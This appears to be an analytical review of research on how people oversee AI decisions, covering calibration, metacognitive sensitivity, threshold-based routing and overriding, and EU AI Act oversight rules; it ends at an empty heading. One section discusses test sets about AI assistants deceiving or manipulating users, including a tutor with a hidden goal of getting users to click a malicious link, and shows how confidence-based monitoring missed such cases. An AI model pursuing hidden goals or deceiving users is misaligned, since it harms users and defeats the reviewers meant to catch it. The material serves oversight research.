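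Cau and Spano also looked at two personality traits, need for cognition (enjoying demanding thinking) and actively open-minded thinking (which includes weighing evidence against one's favoured view and considering other people's opinions). In the first study, neither trait was related to accuracy or calibration. In the second, people with a high need for cognition rated their own performance higher but were no more accurate. Open-minded thinkers were more accurate, agreed with the AI more often and rejected less of its correct advice. People already differed in these traits before the studies, so the results don't show that teaching someone to be more open-minded would have the same effect.

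Better calibration can improve decisions when the choice depends mainly on how well a person usually performs. In *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, Ngai and Gilbert (2026) asked participants to remember where to drag certain circles on a screen, either from memory or with reminders. Each correct circle earned 10 points from memory, or between 2 and 9 points with reminders. Someone who gets 60% right from memory and 100% with reminders should use reminders whenever a correct circle earns more than 6 points that way. People in such experiments usually use reminders too often.

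In the first experiment, with 164 people, some predicted their score on five practice rounds and then saw how they had done. Their later predictions were better calibrated, and their use of reminders was closer to the best policy. The result was the same in a second experiment with 416 people, where making predictions without feedback did not help.

An earlier experiment by Engeler and Gilbert used nine practice rounds and also improved calibration, but people kept using too many reminders. Ngai and Gilbert added a bonus for high scores and a more sensitive version of the task, and either change could explain why they found an effect. The bonus may have given people a reason to act on what they had learned about themselves.

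This is a change in calibration and in bias towards using an aid. It required no sensitivity, because participants only needed to know how good their memory was on average. A reviewer deciding how readily to accept an AI's advice in general faces a similar choice. However, reminders are rarely wrong, while the reviewer must also judge how good the AI is. The tutorial by He and colleagues is a reason for caution, because people who had underestimated themselves used the AI's advice worse after it.

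### Making people think first

Another approach is to change how people make the decision instead of training them. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, borrowed "cognitive forcing" from medicine, where checklists and diagnostic time-outs make doctors stop and think. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and choose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI found the right ingredient 75% of the time.

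In the simple designs, the AI's suggestion and explanation appeared immediately, sometimes with a note that the AI was unsure. In the forcing designs, people had to ask for the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or answer before seeing it.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the AI's ingredient when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
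| Chose the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance but barely changed overall accuracy, so people must have done worse when the AI was right. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, the averages imply that when it was right, people chose the correct ingredient about 67% of the time with cognitive forcing and about 72% of the time when the suggestion appeared at once.

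People therefore followed less advice of both kinds, but the drop was larger for wrong advice (16 points) than for correct advice (about 5). Reliance bias moved towards rejecting advice, and advice discrimination seems to have improved. Some of that improvement may only mean that people did more of the work themselves, since someone who never looked at the suggestions would probably still match the correct ones more often than the wrong ones. Buçinca and colleagues did not ask how sure people were of each answer, so the experiment does not measure metacognitive sensitivity.

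They also report that cognitive forcing mainly helped people with a high need for cognition. This holds for the full task, which included choosing the best replacement. When the AI was wrong, people with a high need for cognition completed the full task correctly 2% of the time without forcing and 11% with it, while the change for the others was too small to distinguish from chance. But both groups got much better at finding the right ingredient, from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%. Participants found the forcing designs more complex than the simple ones, which could make them hard to introduce at work.

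Later research suggests that having people answer before they see the AI's advice is a less reliable remedy than it first appeared. Cau and Spano cite several studies in which this raised accuracy because people accepted more advice, including more wrong advice. In Kokje and colleagues' face-matching experiment, delaying the advice did not reduce over-reliance when all cases were counted.

Some interventions increase effort without evidence that they improve judgement. In a pilot study reported in *Mind Over Machine*, Schneider and Kharlamova (2025) made ChatGPT's warning about possible errors more prominent. People took longer and did more to regulate their own work. Schneider and Kharlamova interpret this as a sign of better metacognition, but a person can spend longer on every answer without getting better at noticing which ones are wrong.

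### Feedback on how people use AI

In the largest recent trial, Maier and colleagues tried to change how much work people hand over to an AI. In August 2026, they had 704 people in Britain practise ten fraction problems and then take a six-question test without help. One group practised without AI, and four had a chatbot that gave hints by default and complete answers only on request.

After each practice problem, two of the groups with AI saw a short note written by a language model. It described what they had asked the chatbot for, explained what that meant for their practice and suggested something to notice. In two groups, one of which also got the notes, a correct answer earned 10 points with no help or only hints, 5 if the participant had asked for a partial result and 1 if they had asked for the complete answer.

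| Group | Practice problems on which people asked for the complete answer | Correct on the final test | Average type 2 AUC | People with an AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 65% | 0.75 | 82 of 146 |
| AI only | 18% | 62% | 0.70 | 74 of 137 |
| AI with feedback | 13% | 67% | 0.75 | 80 of 144 |
| AI with points for less help | 15% | 58% | 0.76 | 90 of 138 |
| AI with both | 10% | 64% | 0.72 | 75 of 139 |

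Feedback roughly halved the odds that someone would ask the chatbot for a complete answer, mainly by making repeat requests less common. People who had just asked for one complete answer asked for the next one 70% of the time without feedback and 56% with it. The points system had no clear effect on requests for complete answers, but it made people use the chatbot less overall.

Feedback also raised test scores by about 5 percentage points, but this result is less certain. Maier and colleagues predicted an improvement and tested only for that, which gave a p-value of 0.03. A test for a change in either direction would have given 0.06. People who got feedback also did only about as well as those who had practised without AI, and access to the chatbot had not clearly harmed learning.

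The AUCs ranged from 0.70 to 0.76 and did not differ reliably between groups. The feedback group's AUC was 0.05 higher than the AI-only group's, but the margin of error on that difference is about ±0.09. Combining the groups gives a more precise comparison. Among people with access to AI, average AUCs with and without feedback were within 0.01 of each other, with a margin of about ±0.06. Feedback is therefore unlikely to have a large effect on sensitivity, at least among the people the analysis could include.

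This restriction matters because 303 people had no AUC. If feedback helped someone go from one mistake to none, they would have dropped out of the AUC analysis.

Calibration did not clearly change either. People in every group underestimated their test scores, by an average of half a question to one question. The trial changed how people used AI, and probably how accurate they were without it, but did not detectably change their self-knowledge.

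This is less surprising than the name "metacognitive feedback" suggests, because the researchers had instructed the language model never to comment on whether an answer was right. Its notes therefore could not teach people when their confidence was justified. Participants saw the correct solution after each practice problem whether or not they received the notes. The trial also tested whether people asked for help, not whether they could tell good advice from bad.

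## Why threshold-based review is said to need metacognitive sensitivity

If training does little to improve how well people know when they are right, employers will mostly have to work with the self-knowledge their staff already have. How much that matters depends on how employers organise the review of an AI's decisions. In threshold-based review, a person's judgment counts only when a confidence value, either the AI's or the person's, falls on one side of a set limit.

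A routing threshold is a cutoff on the AI's confidence. The system decides cases above the cutoff by itself and sends the rest to a person. An accounting system might file a payment under "office supplies" at 95% confidence but send it to a bookkeeper at 55%.

In threshold-based review, a person sees the AI's recommendation and overrides it only when their confidence in a different answer is high enough. For example, a radiologist might keep her own reading when her confidence in it is 4 or 5 out of 5 and otherwise accept the AI's.

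Organisations can use both. The bookkeeper who receives the doubtful payment may also see the AI's suggestion and have to decide whether to override it. The two jobs are still different. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) treats "handover", where a person takes over when the AI reaches the limits of its competence, as less demanding than "error detection", where the person has to notice that a particular output is wrong.

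### Who makes the claim

The strong form of the claim is that threshold-based review improves decisions only if the reviewer has metacognitive sensitivity. Nobody seems to have published it in exactly those words. Several researchers make similar claims, but they differ about whose sensitivity matters and for which threshold.

Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2019) come closest to saying that threshold-based review needs metacognitive sensitivity, in *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*. They studied delegation, in which a person either answers a question or hands it to an AI without seeing the AI's answer. They list three conditions for the pair to outperform its better member: each must know things the other does not, the delegator must recognise which of them suits each case, and the delegator must then follow a sensible rule. They argue that this recognition depends above all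 on "metaknowledge", the ability to judge what one knows. This claim concerns a threshold on the person's own confidence, so it applies more to overriding than to routing.

Lee and colleagues (*PNAS Nexus*, 2025) argue that confidence helps joint decisions only if it separates right answers from wrong ones at least to some degree. They draw on experiments with pairs of people. In one, by Bahrami and colleagues, partners judged which of two displays contained a higher-contrast patch, and discussed it when they disagreed. Pairs gained from combining their judgments when both members were about equally good at the task, but lost when one was much better. The results fit well with a model in which partners tell each other how confident they are. Pescetelli and colleagues later found that pairs gained more when their average metacognitive sensitivity was higher.

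Lee and colleagues apply this mainly to the AI. They want AI systems to report their own sensitivity, perhaps on a thermometer-like scale, so that people know how informative the AI's confidence is. This supports the AI's sensitivity, not the person's, as a precondition for routing. Their article proposes experiments but reports none, and they accept that people who have this information may still do a poor job of combining their own answer with the AI's.

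*Knowing What You Know* (Sinha and Pandey, 2026) makes the broadest claim, that a reviewer's value depends primarily on "metacognitive calibration". The paper uses this term to mean correcting the AI when, and only when, it is wrong, which is closer to advice discrimination than to calibration. Sinha and Pandey analysed six months of records from an accounting system in which 483 bookkeepers checked an AI's entries. The records contain no confidence ratings, so they used signs of decisiveness instead, such as how quickly bookkeepers decided and how rarely they revised their own decisions.

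Decisiveness was a poor guide to reviewers' reliability. Among bookkeepers who rarely revised their decisions, 99.2% of one group's corrections survived, meaning that no other reviewer overturned them, compared with only 5.2% of another group's. The unreliable group scored higher for decisiveness. Sinha and Pandey formed the groups by survival rate, so the size of the gap proves little, but the result is a good reason not to pick reviewers by how sure they seem. Experience was not a useful guide either, since corrections survived about 99% of the time both in people's first week and after their sixteenth.

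Gaube and colleagues also treat an ability to discriminate as a precondition. They describe monitoring an AI as a signal detection task in which people succeed only if they have the relevant cues, notice them and interpret them correctly. Those cues include outputs that break the rules of a field, so a reviewer who knows the field well might meet this condition without much insight into her own accuracy.

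### When overriding beats accepting everything

The case for metacognitive sensitivity as a precondition is strongest for the override threshold, as simple arithmetic shows. The arithmetic covers only two-option cases where the reviewer and the AI disagree, so exactly one of them is right. Let q be the share of these cases in which the AI is right, H the share of the AI's wrong answers that the reviewer overrides, and F the share of its right answers that she overrides.

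Accepting everything gets a share q of the cases right. With overrides, the share becomes:

q × (1 − F) + (1 − q) × H

The gain from overriding is the difference between the two:

gain = (1 − q) × H − q × F

This is positive only when:

H ÷ F > q ÷ (1 − q)

If the AI is right in 60 of 100 disagreements, the reviewer will correct more errors than she introduces only if she overrides wrong answers at more than 1.5 times the rate at which she overrides right ones. If the AI is right in 90, she must override wrong answers at more than nine times that rate.

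If the reviewer's confidence carries no information about which of these answers are right, a threshold on it selects right and wrong advice for override equally often, so H equals F and their ratio is 1. That ratio is too low for overriding to help whenever the AI is right in more than half of the disagreements. A stricter threshold lowers both rates together, which only reduces the loss. Her best option is then never to override, which makes the review pointless.

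To find out how much sensitivity is enough, suppose that her confidence on the disputed cases follows two bell curves of equal width, one for cases where she is right and one for cases where she is wrong. The distance between their centres is d′. She overrides when her confidence is more than t standard deviations above its average for her wrong answers, which gives:

H = Φ(d′ − t)

F = Φ(−t)

best t = d′ ÷ 2 + ln(q ÷ (1 − q)) ÷ d′

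A d′ of 1 corresponds to a type 2 AUC of 0.76 on the disputed cases, and a d′ of 2 to an AUC of 0.92. The table gives the results when the reviewer uses the best threshold, with the gain in percentage points on the disputed cases only.

| AI right in disagreements (q) | Reviewer's d′ | Wrong advice overridden (H) | Right advice overridden (F) | Gain over accepting everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
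| 60% | 1 | 54% | 18% | 10.5 |
| 60% | 2 | 79% | 11% | 24.6 |
| 75% | 1 | 27% | 5% | 2.7 |
| 75% | 2 | 67% | 6% | 12.3 |
| 90% | 1 | 4% | 0.3% | 0.1 |
| 90% | 2 | 46% | 2% | 3.0 |

The more often the AI is right, the more sensitive a reviewer must be to improve on its decisions. A reviewer with a d′ of 1 is useful when the AI is right in 60% of disagreements but almost useless when it is right in 90%. In the second case, she should override the AI in only about 8 of every 1,000 disagreements, and about 3 of those overrides would be wrong.

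The H ÷ F required rises quickly as the AI becomes more accurate. If the reviewer and the AI make their mistakes independently, H ÷ F must exceed the AI's odds of being right divided by the reviewer's. For a reviewer who is right 80% of the time (odds of 4), H ÷ F must exceed 4.75 if the AI is right 95% of the time and 24.75 if it is right 99% of the time.

Many people fall well short of these figures. Fernandes and colleagues' participants who worked without AI had an average AUC of 0.61, which corresponds to a d′ of only about 0.4. If their confidence were equally informative on disputed cases, the best threshold would gain them about 1.6 points at a q of 60% and almost nothing at 90%.

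People with higher metacognitive sensitivity make better partners when something else sets the threshold for them. Li and Steyvers, in *The Importance of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Human-AI Decision-Making*, paired each person's answers on an image-sorting task with those of 20 versions of image classifiers. A computer rule then chose between the two answers, based on how often each party had been right at each level of confidence. Pairs did better when the person's confidence was more informative, even after the researchers adjusted for both parties' accuracy. The effect was modest. Taken at face value, their estimate implies that an AUC 0.1 higher adds about 0.6 of a percentage point to the pair's performance.

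### Human Correction and the "dominance trap"

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, reach the same inequality in a different way. They ask exactly when a person and an AI achieve complementarity, which they call synergy. They consider only how often the person's first answer, the AI's answer and the final decision are right, and assume nothing about how people think or combine the two answers.

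They define three conditions:

- Agreement: when the person and the AI give the same answer, that answer becomes the final decision.
- Human Correction: when the final decision follows the person against the AI, the AI is wrong more than half the time.
- Algorithmic Correction: when the final decision follows the AI against the person, the person is wrong more than half the time.

They prove that, given Agreement, complementarity occurs if and only if Human Correction and Algorithmic Correction both hold. Human Correction is the inequality derived above, (1 − q) × H > q × F, which means that most overrides are right. Algorithmic Correction means that most acceptances of disputed advice are right.

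If someone overrides right and wrong advice equally often, Human Correction requires the AI to be right in fewer than half of the disagreements, while Algorithmic Correction requires it to be right in more than half. These conditions cannot both hold, so a person who cannot tell good advice from bad can never produce complementarity by choosing between their own answer and the AI's, regardless of which is more accurate or where the threshold lies.

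When the AI is more accurate than the human, only Human Correction needs checking. The AI is then right in most disagreements, so if most overrides are right, most acceptances must be right too.

Campagner and colleagues applied these conditions to seven two-stage clinical studies, some with a real AI and some with a simulated one. Their published counts are enough to work out q, H and F for each study:

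| Study | q | H | F | H ÷ F | Ratio it must exceed | Complementarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI scans | 56% | 91% | 84% | 1.08 | 1.27 | No |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | 68% | 86% | 59% | 1.45 | 2.08 | No |
| Bleeding risk in colonoscopy videos | 68% | 85% | 63% | 1.34 | 2.11 | No |
| Inflammation in capsule endoscopy | 57% | 85% | 66% | 1.29 | 1.35 | No |
| Severity of ulcerative colitis | 45% | 78% | 66% | 1.17 | 0.82 | Yes |
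| Colorectal lesions | 42% | 64% | 23% | 2.74 | 0.72 | Yes |
| Spinal X-rays | 48% | 90% | 19% | 4.70 | 0.94 | Yes |

In all four studies without complementarity, Human Correction failed and the AI was more accurate than the clinicians. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap". They suggest that a strong AI can make people less involved, so that people stop correcting its mistakes.

The counts do not fit that explanation well. In the four failures, clinicians overrode 85% to 91% of the AI's wrong answers, so they were still correcting its mistakes. But they also overrode 59% to 84% of its right answers. They overrode too often, and advice to stay more involved or sceptical could easily have made this worse. A simpler explanation is that a more accurate AI raises the ratio a reviewer has to reach, and these clinicians didn't reach it. The studies also covered different tasks and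 clinicians, so they cannot show that a stronger AI changed anyone's behaviour.

Better judgment of advice did not reliably separate success from failure either. The clinicians' advice discrimination, measured as d′, was 0.33 for the knee scans and 0.34 for ulcerative colitis, yet only the colitis study achieved complementarity. The clinicians reading heart tracings had a d′ of 0.83 but did not achieve it. The three successes differed from the failures in that the clinicians were right in more than half of their disagreements with the AI, which made the required ratio less than 1.

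Choosing between the clinician's answer and the AI's also explains only part of the colitis result. Out of 4,336 decisions, clinicians' final answers were correct 70 more times than their first answers. Of that net gain, 33 came from cases where the clinician and the AI had disagreed. The other 37 came from cases where they had agreed, because clinicians abandoned a shared wrong answer 52 times and a shared right answer only 15 times. Some clinicians may have noticed more on a second look.

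Campagner and colleagues have a more general theorem for such cases, which doesn't require Agreement. The net gain from settling disagreements has to exceed any net loss from abandoning shared answers. With the spinal X-rays, clinicians abandoned 16 shared right answers and only 10 shared wrong ones, but they settled disagreements well enough that accuracy still rose by 9 points.

Campagner and colleagues describe Human Correction as the behaviour that metacognitive sensitivity makes possible, but add that it cannot be reduced to how well confidence separates right from wrong answers. Their analysis uses the correctness of answers and no confidence ratings, so it tests whether correction matters but does not show what produces it.

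### When the AI chooses the cases

Routing, by contrast, need not use the reviewer's confidence. Suppose an AI gets 900 of 1,000 two-option cases right. The 100 cases in which it is least confident go to a reviewer, who decides them without seeing the AI's answers. The AI would have got 55 of these right, and the reviewer gets 70 right. She is equally sure of every answer, so she has no metacognitive sensitivity, but total accuracy still rises from 90% to 91.5%.

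The gain depends on two accuracies:

gain = share of cases sent × (reviewer's accuracy on them − AI's accuracy on them)

If the AI had no metacognitive sensitivity, its confidence would be unrelated to whether it was right. The 100 cases would then be an ordinary sample, and the AI would have got about 90 of them right. Handing them to a reviewer who gets 70% right would lower total accuracy to 88%.

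Fügener and colleagues' first experiment shows that such a gain is possible with real answers. Choosing from ten possible labels for each of 100 pictures, an image classifier got 77.0% right, and people working alone averaged 71.7%. The researchers then used the person's answer when the classifier's estimated chance of being right was below 71.7%, and the classifier's otherwise. Accuracy rose to 87.0%, close to the 89.9% that an ideal choice between the two would have given. The combined answers were less accurate than the classifier's alone for only three of the 146 people.

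The rule used the classifier's confidence and people's average accuracy, but not how sure anyone was of a particular picture, so it is a clear counterexample to the strong claim. However, the researchers combined the human and AI labels afterwards. Everyone had labelled all 100 pictures, so nobody had to work through a set of difficult cases knowing that the AI's confidence in them was low.

In the accounting records, Sinha and Pandey trained a separate model to estimate the chance that a bookkeeper would confirm each of the AI's entries. They then simulated sending the 20% of entries with the lowest estimates to people. Bookkeepers had corrected 92.5% of those entries. Because reviewers would see few correct entries that they could wrongly override, they need to know the correct entry much more than they need to know when to trust themselves. But the records count a bookkeeper's correction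 as the truth, so they can't be used to measure how often the bookkeepers were wrong. The figures also imply that about one in ten of the entries the system accepted automatically would have needed correction, and even a better reviewer could not fix those because they would not be sent for review.

Sinha and Pandey argue that the system should send a case to a person only where the person's judgment is better, and they treat low AI confidence as a sign that it is. But low AI confidence doesn't always mean the person will do better. With a blurred invoice, for example, neither may be able to read it. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), the system sent people 122 low-confidence questions, of which the AI would have answered 46 (38%) correctly. That leaves plenty of room for improvement, but sending the questions to people helps only if they would get more than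 38% of them right.

If the reviewer also sees the AI's answer, she must still decide whether to override it, but the decision is easier. Suppose her mistakes and the AI's are independent in the example with 100 cases. She and the AI then disagree on 48 cases, and the AI is right in only about a third of those, so she would do well by overriding every time. Good routing can therefore reduce the sensitivity she needs when deciding whether to override, because it changes q.

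### A sensitive reviewer with a bad threshold

Sensitivity isn't sufficient either. If an AI is right in 90% of disagreements, a reviewer with a d′ of 2, which is exceptionally good, can gain 3 percentage points of accuracy over accepting everything by using the best threshold. But if she treats herself and the AI as equals and puts her threshold midway between the two bell curves, she overrides 84% of the wrong advice and 16% of the right advice. Because right advice is nine times as common, she ends up 6 points worse off than if she had accepted everything.

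The people in Berger and colleagues' ten datasets seem to have made the same mistake. When they disagreed with the AI, they did about 10 points worse than if they had always accepted its advice. With the best threshold and the same advice discrimination, they would have done about 1 point better than always accepting, so they needed greater sensitivity only to gain much more than that.

The best threshold can also change from case to case. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) uses signal detection theory to model a person working with an alarm. In this model, the best policy is to use two criteria, requiring less evidence to report a problem when the alarm has sounded and more when it hasn't. How far apart the criteria should be depends partly on how good the alarm is.

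The reviewer does best to override the AI when her chance of being right, given that it disagrees with her, is above 50%. Finding that threshold requires calibration on the disputed cases, and her metacognitive sensitivity determines how much she can gain from using it. A doctor who is right in 80% of all cases may be right in only 20% of those where the AI disagrees, and she can't learn this from her usual sense of confidence.

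Fügener and colleagues' other results illustrate the difficulty. When people could hand pictures to the classifier, accuracy was 74.0%, which was not reliably better than people alone and was below the classifier's 77.0%. In a second experiment, participants rated their certainty from 1 to 4, and one group's pictures went to the classifier automatically unless the person gave the top rating. This rule was more accurate than letting people choose, but only about as accurate as the classifier alone.

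People in the comparison group showed a fair amount of self-knowledge, although the researchers conclude that people could not assess their own abilities. Among the pictures this group kept, accuracy rose with certainty, from 43% at the lowest rating to 52%, 68% and 87% at the highest. A likelier problem than poor self-assessment is that people were most certain about pictures that were also easy for the classifier, so their certainty did not show where they were more likely than the classifier to be right. If the automatic rule did no better than the classifier alone, the classifier must have been about as accurate as people on the pictures they kept.

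### The claim that survives

The strong claim is therefore false for routing, where a reviewer with no self-knowledge can help if she is more accurate than the AI on the cases she receives. A narrower version holds for overriding. Suppose there are two options, both kinds of error are equally harmful, and the AI is right in most disagreements. Letting the reviewer override when her confidence passes a threshold then beats accepting every recommendation only if her confidence on the disputed cases separates her right answers from her wrong ones well enough for H ÷ F to exceed q ÷ (1 − q).

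The requirement is stricter with more than two options, because rejecting a wrong answer helps only if the reviewer then picks the right one. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, people who rejected one of the AI's wrong suggestions gave the right answer only 28.9% of the time. At that rate, H ÷ F would have to be about three and a half times as high as with two options.

Metacognitive sensitivity can become unnecessary when one kind of error is much more harmful than the other. Suppose an AI's verdict of "healthy" is right in 90% of the cases where a radiologist disagrees with it, but missing a cancer is more than nine times as bad as a needless biopsy. The radiologist then does better by overriding every such verdict than by accepting them all. This policy requires no sensitivity and hardly requires a threshold, since a hospital could order a biopsy whenever the radiologist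 or the AI suspects cancer, a rule that Campagner and colleagues call "diagnostic alertness".

The narrower claim also covers only thresholds on the reviewer's own confidence. Overriding requires advice discrimination, which a reviewer can get from other sources. She might look up a fact, notice a gap in the AI's reasoning, or override only when the AI reports low confidence, as in the switch-point model in *Beyond Accuracy*. Someone who is equally sure of all her answers could still use any of these to reject wrong advice more often than right advice. If she can rely only on her confidence, it has to be informative about the cases where she and the AI disagree.

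## How threshold-based review performs in practice

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (May 2026) found that people did worse than an AI on the questions where the AI's confidence was lowest, unless they had its help.

The researchers tested GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, on 1,586 questions from eight test sets. Some questions needed specialist knowledge, web searches or close reading of a long story. Others asked whether an AI assistant in a transcript was behaving suspiciously. The model answered each question 20 times, and the researchers took its most common answer and its average confidence in that answer. About 420 people recruited online also answered the questions and rated their confidence, without seeing the model's answers. They could search the internet and use AI tools, but could not rely on AI alone.

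On the 952 test questions, the AI was right 68.9% of the time, and the majority answer of three people was right 49.9% of the time. The simplest routing rule used people's answer whenever the AI's confidence fell below a threshold. Other rules also required people to be confident enough, or more confident than the AI. The best rules reached 69.3%, about four more correct answers than the AI alone, which could easily be chance.

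Taking people's confidence into account raised accuracy by only 0.1 of a percentage point. This is weak evidence against the value of human self-knowledge, because the rules used the AI's answer for at least 93% of questions. People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of questions, so using the correct answer whenever either had it would have raised accuracy to about 78%.

### Review of the AI's least confident answers

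The researchers selected the questions on which the model was least confident, taking the bottom tenth of most test sets and the bottom fifth of one, and used 122 of them for testing. Three people answered each question without seeing the model's answers, and three others saw its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation.

| | AI right (46 questions) | AI wrong (76 questions) | All 122 |
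|---|---|---|---|
| People without the AI's answers | 43.5% | 19.3% | 28.4% |
| People shown its top two answers | 60.9% | 24.6% | 38.3% |
| AI alone | 100% | 0% | 37.7% |

If the system had given each of these low-confidence questions to one person, accuracy on them would have fallen from 38% to 28%. Low confidence correctly identified questions the AI was likely to get wrong, but people found them hard too. Of the 366 answers people gave without the AI's answer, 78 were wrong where the AI was right and 44 were right where the AI was wrong, so when exactly one of the two was right, it was the AI 64% of the time.

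Showing people the AI's top two answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 points on questions the AI got right and by 5.3 points on questions it got wrong. The margins of error are wide enough that the 5.3-point gain could be due to chance, as could the difference between the two gains. The researchers attribute the pattern to over-reliance, and people did adopt one of the suggestions 61% of the time when the AI's main answer was wrong, compared with 77% when it was right. But because the assisted participants gave no first answer, the 61% includes people who would have made the same mistake anyway. The suggestions also did not make people less accurate on the questions the AI got wrong, although accuracy had little room to fall because people got only 19% of those questions right without help.

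Perfect judgment about whether to trust the AI or oneself would have raised accuracy on these questions to only 50%, 12 points above the AI alone, because neither the AI nor an unassisted person had the right answer to the other half. Reviewers of the hardest cases therefore need to know the subject or have a way to find the answer, as well as know when to trust themselves. These participants were not specialists, and an accountant or a doctor might do much better on hard cases from their own field.

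### Errors that a confidence threshold misses

In three of the test sets, the task was to judge whether an AI assistant was deceiving or manipulating someone. GPT-5-mini was right 77% of the time on these, but the type 2 AUC of its confidence was about 0.5, so using a confidence threshold to choose cases for human review would have found its errors little better than choosing cases at random. Recalibrating the confidence scores could not fix this.

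People might still help with such questions. In one set, an AI tutor sometimes had a hidden goal, such as getting the user to click a suspicious link. The AI reviewer tended to catch technical threats like this, while people tended to catch tutors trying to get someone's email address. The researchers suggest that a system could route cases by type instead of by confidence. They noticed the pattern by reading a small number of disagreements afterwards, so it needs testing on new cases.

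They also applied the threshold to parts of a question. GPT-5-mini split each question into smaller ones, answered them, and got human help on those where its confidence was below 80%. This helped with questions that required several separate facts, raising accuracy from 45% to 55% on one set. But the final answer was wrong on all 17 questions about deception. In one case, a tutor was trying to get a user to click a malicious link, and the model split the conversation into ten questions about gardening. None was about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously, so there was no low-confidence answer on that point to trigger human help.

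### Using a second model to choose cases

In November 2026, Sinha and Pandey published records of 541,621 reviews from an accounting system in everyday use. Bookkeepers confirmed the AI's entry in 71% of the reviews and corrected it in the rest.

Sinha and Pandey trained the second model to estimate the chance that a bookkeeper would confirm an entry. Its inputs included the AI's own confidence score, how often bookkeepers had confirmed entries for the same vendor, and how unusual the amount was. The table shows what their percentages imply for 1,000 entries if people review the 20% with the lowest estimates, or the same number chosen by the AI's confidence score alone.

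| | Second model's estimate | AI's own confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to a person, needed correction | 185 | 166 |
| Sent to a person, already correct | 15 | 34 |
| Accepted automatically, needed correction | 76 | 95 |

The system missed 29.1% of the entries that needed correction when it used the second model, compared with 36.3% when it used the AI's own confidence. For the same amount of human work, the second model would catch about 19 more errors per 1,000 entries.

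This advantage comes from better sensitivity, although Sinha and Pandey attribute it to better calibration. Only the order of the entries determines which fall in the lowest 20%. Recalibrating the AI's own confidence raised its AUC only from 0.662 to 0.672, while the second model's AUC was 0.845. The second model ranked entries better because it had more information.

Some of the errors may have been easy to find. The second model's inputs included whether the AI had filled in a vendor and an account, and a bookkeeper would probably have to correct an entry with a blank field. The reported figures for the AI's own confidence are also hard to reconcile. A score that puts 64% of the errors in the first fifth of entries would have an AUC of about 0.80 even if it ordered the rest at random, well above the reported 0.662. The size of the second model's advantage is therefore uncertain.

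### What the accounting records show about reviewers

Sinha and Pandey's conclusions about which bookkeepers are worth keeping in the process need more caution. Both work for Docyt, the company whose system they studied. They inferred confidence from behaviour and treated every correction that survived as right. But a bookkeeper usually looks after the same clients for months, so a wrong correction may survive because nobody else checked it.

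This measure also ignores confirmations, so a bookkeeper's score doesn't fall when they approve an AI mistake, even though that is over-reliance. At best, override survival shows how many of a person's overrides were right, but not how many of the AI's mistakes they caught.

Corrections made by "experts" survived 99.2% of the time, compared with 5.2% for "overconfident" reviewers. Sinha and Pandey created these groups by taking reviewers who rarely changed their own decisions and splitting them at a survival rate of 85%, so some gap was inevitable. A gap this large suggests that the overconfident group made very few corrections. It contained 16% of the bookkeeper-client pairs in the study, yet roughly 98.5% of all corrections survived. If the 5.2% counts every correction equally, the group made less than 2% of the total, or about five per pair over six months.

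People who almost never correct the AI may have a reliance bias towards accepting its entries, whether or not they are overconfident. The scoring system would also have favoured them because it gave points for consistency, measured by how many times in a row someone made the same kind of decision. A person who confirms everything has one long run. So "overconfident" reviewers may have scored higher than "experts" partly because routine approval earned points.

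The overall confirmation rate of 71% does not show whether bookkeepers relied on the AI too much. If the AI was right 71% of the time, perfect reviewers would confirm 71% of its entries, but so would reviewers who approved many mistakes and wrongly changed an equal number of correct entries.

### What EU law asks of reviewers

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. Under Article 14, the people responsible for oversight must be able to interpret the AI's output correctly, to disregard, override or reverse it, and to stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias.

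Under the AI Act, companies that develop the systems have to enable overseers to be aware of automation bias. Organisations that use the systems have to choose overseers with the necessary skills (Article 26(2)). *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that only the developer has a duty to enable this awareness, although the bias also depends on motivation, organisation and working conditions, which the organisation using the system controls. The abstract of the journal version also identifies enforcement of the awareness requirement as a legal challenge.

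Article 14 mentions only the bias towards accepting AI recommendations, but the people in Berger and colleagues' datasets mostly leaned towards rejecting them. Warning such people about automation bias could make their decisions worse.

These rules do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use and 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the delay covers sections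 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Those sections include Articles 14 and 26.

The regulation also weakened a training requirement that already applied. Organisations used to have to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now they have to take measures to help them develop that knowledge.

None of these provisions requires evidence that reviewers can tell right outputs from wrong ones. An organisation could apparently comply by appointing a qualified person, explaining automation bias and providing an override button, without checking whether that person's overrides were right. The technical standards could still require such evidence.

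Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that overseers need the power to change what happens, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control and suitable intentions. A reviewer who can override the AI but can't tell when it is wrong lacks the necessary knowledge. Sterz and colleagues also discuss a proposal by Green, a critic of oversight rules, to require human oversight of an AI system only after there is evidence that people can oversee it.

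### The data protection supervisor's analysis

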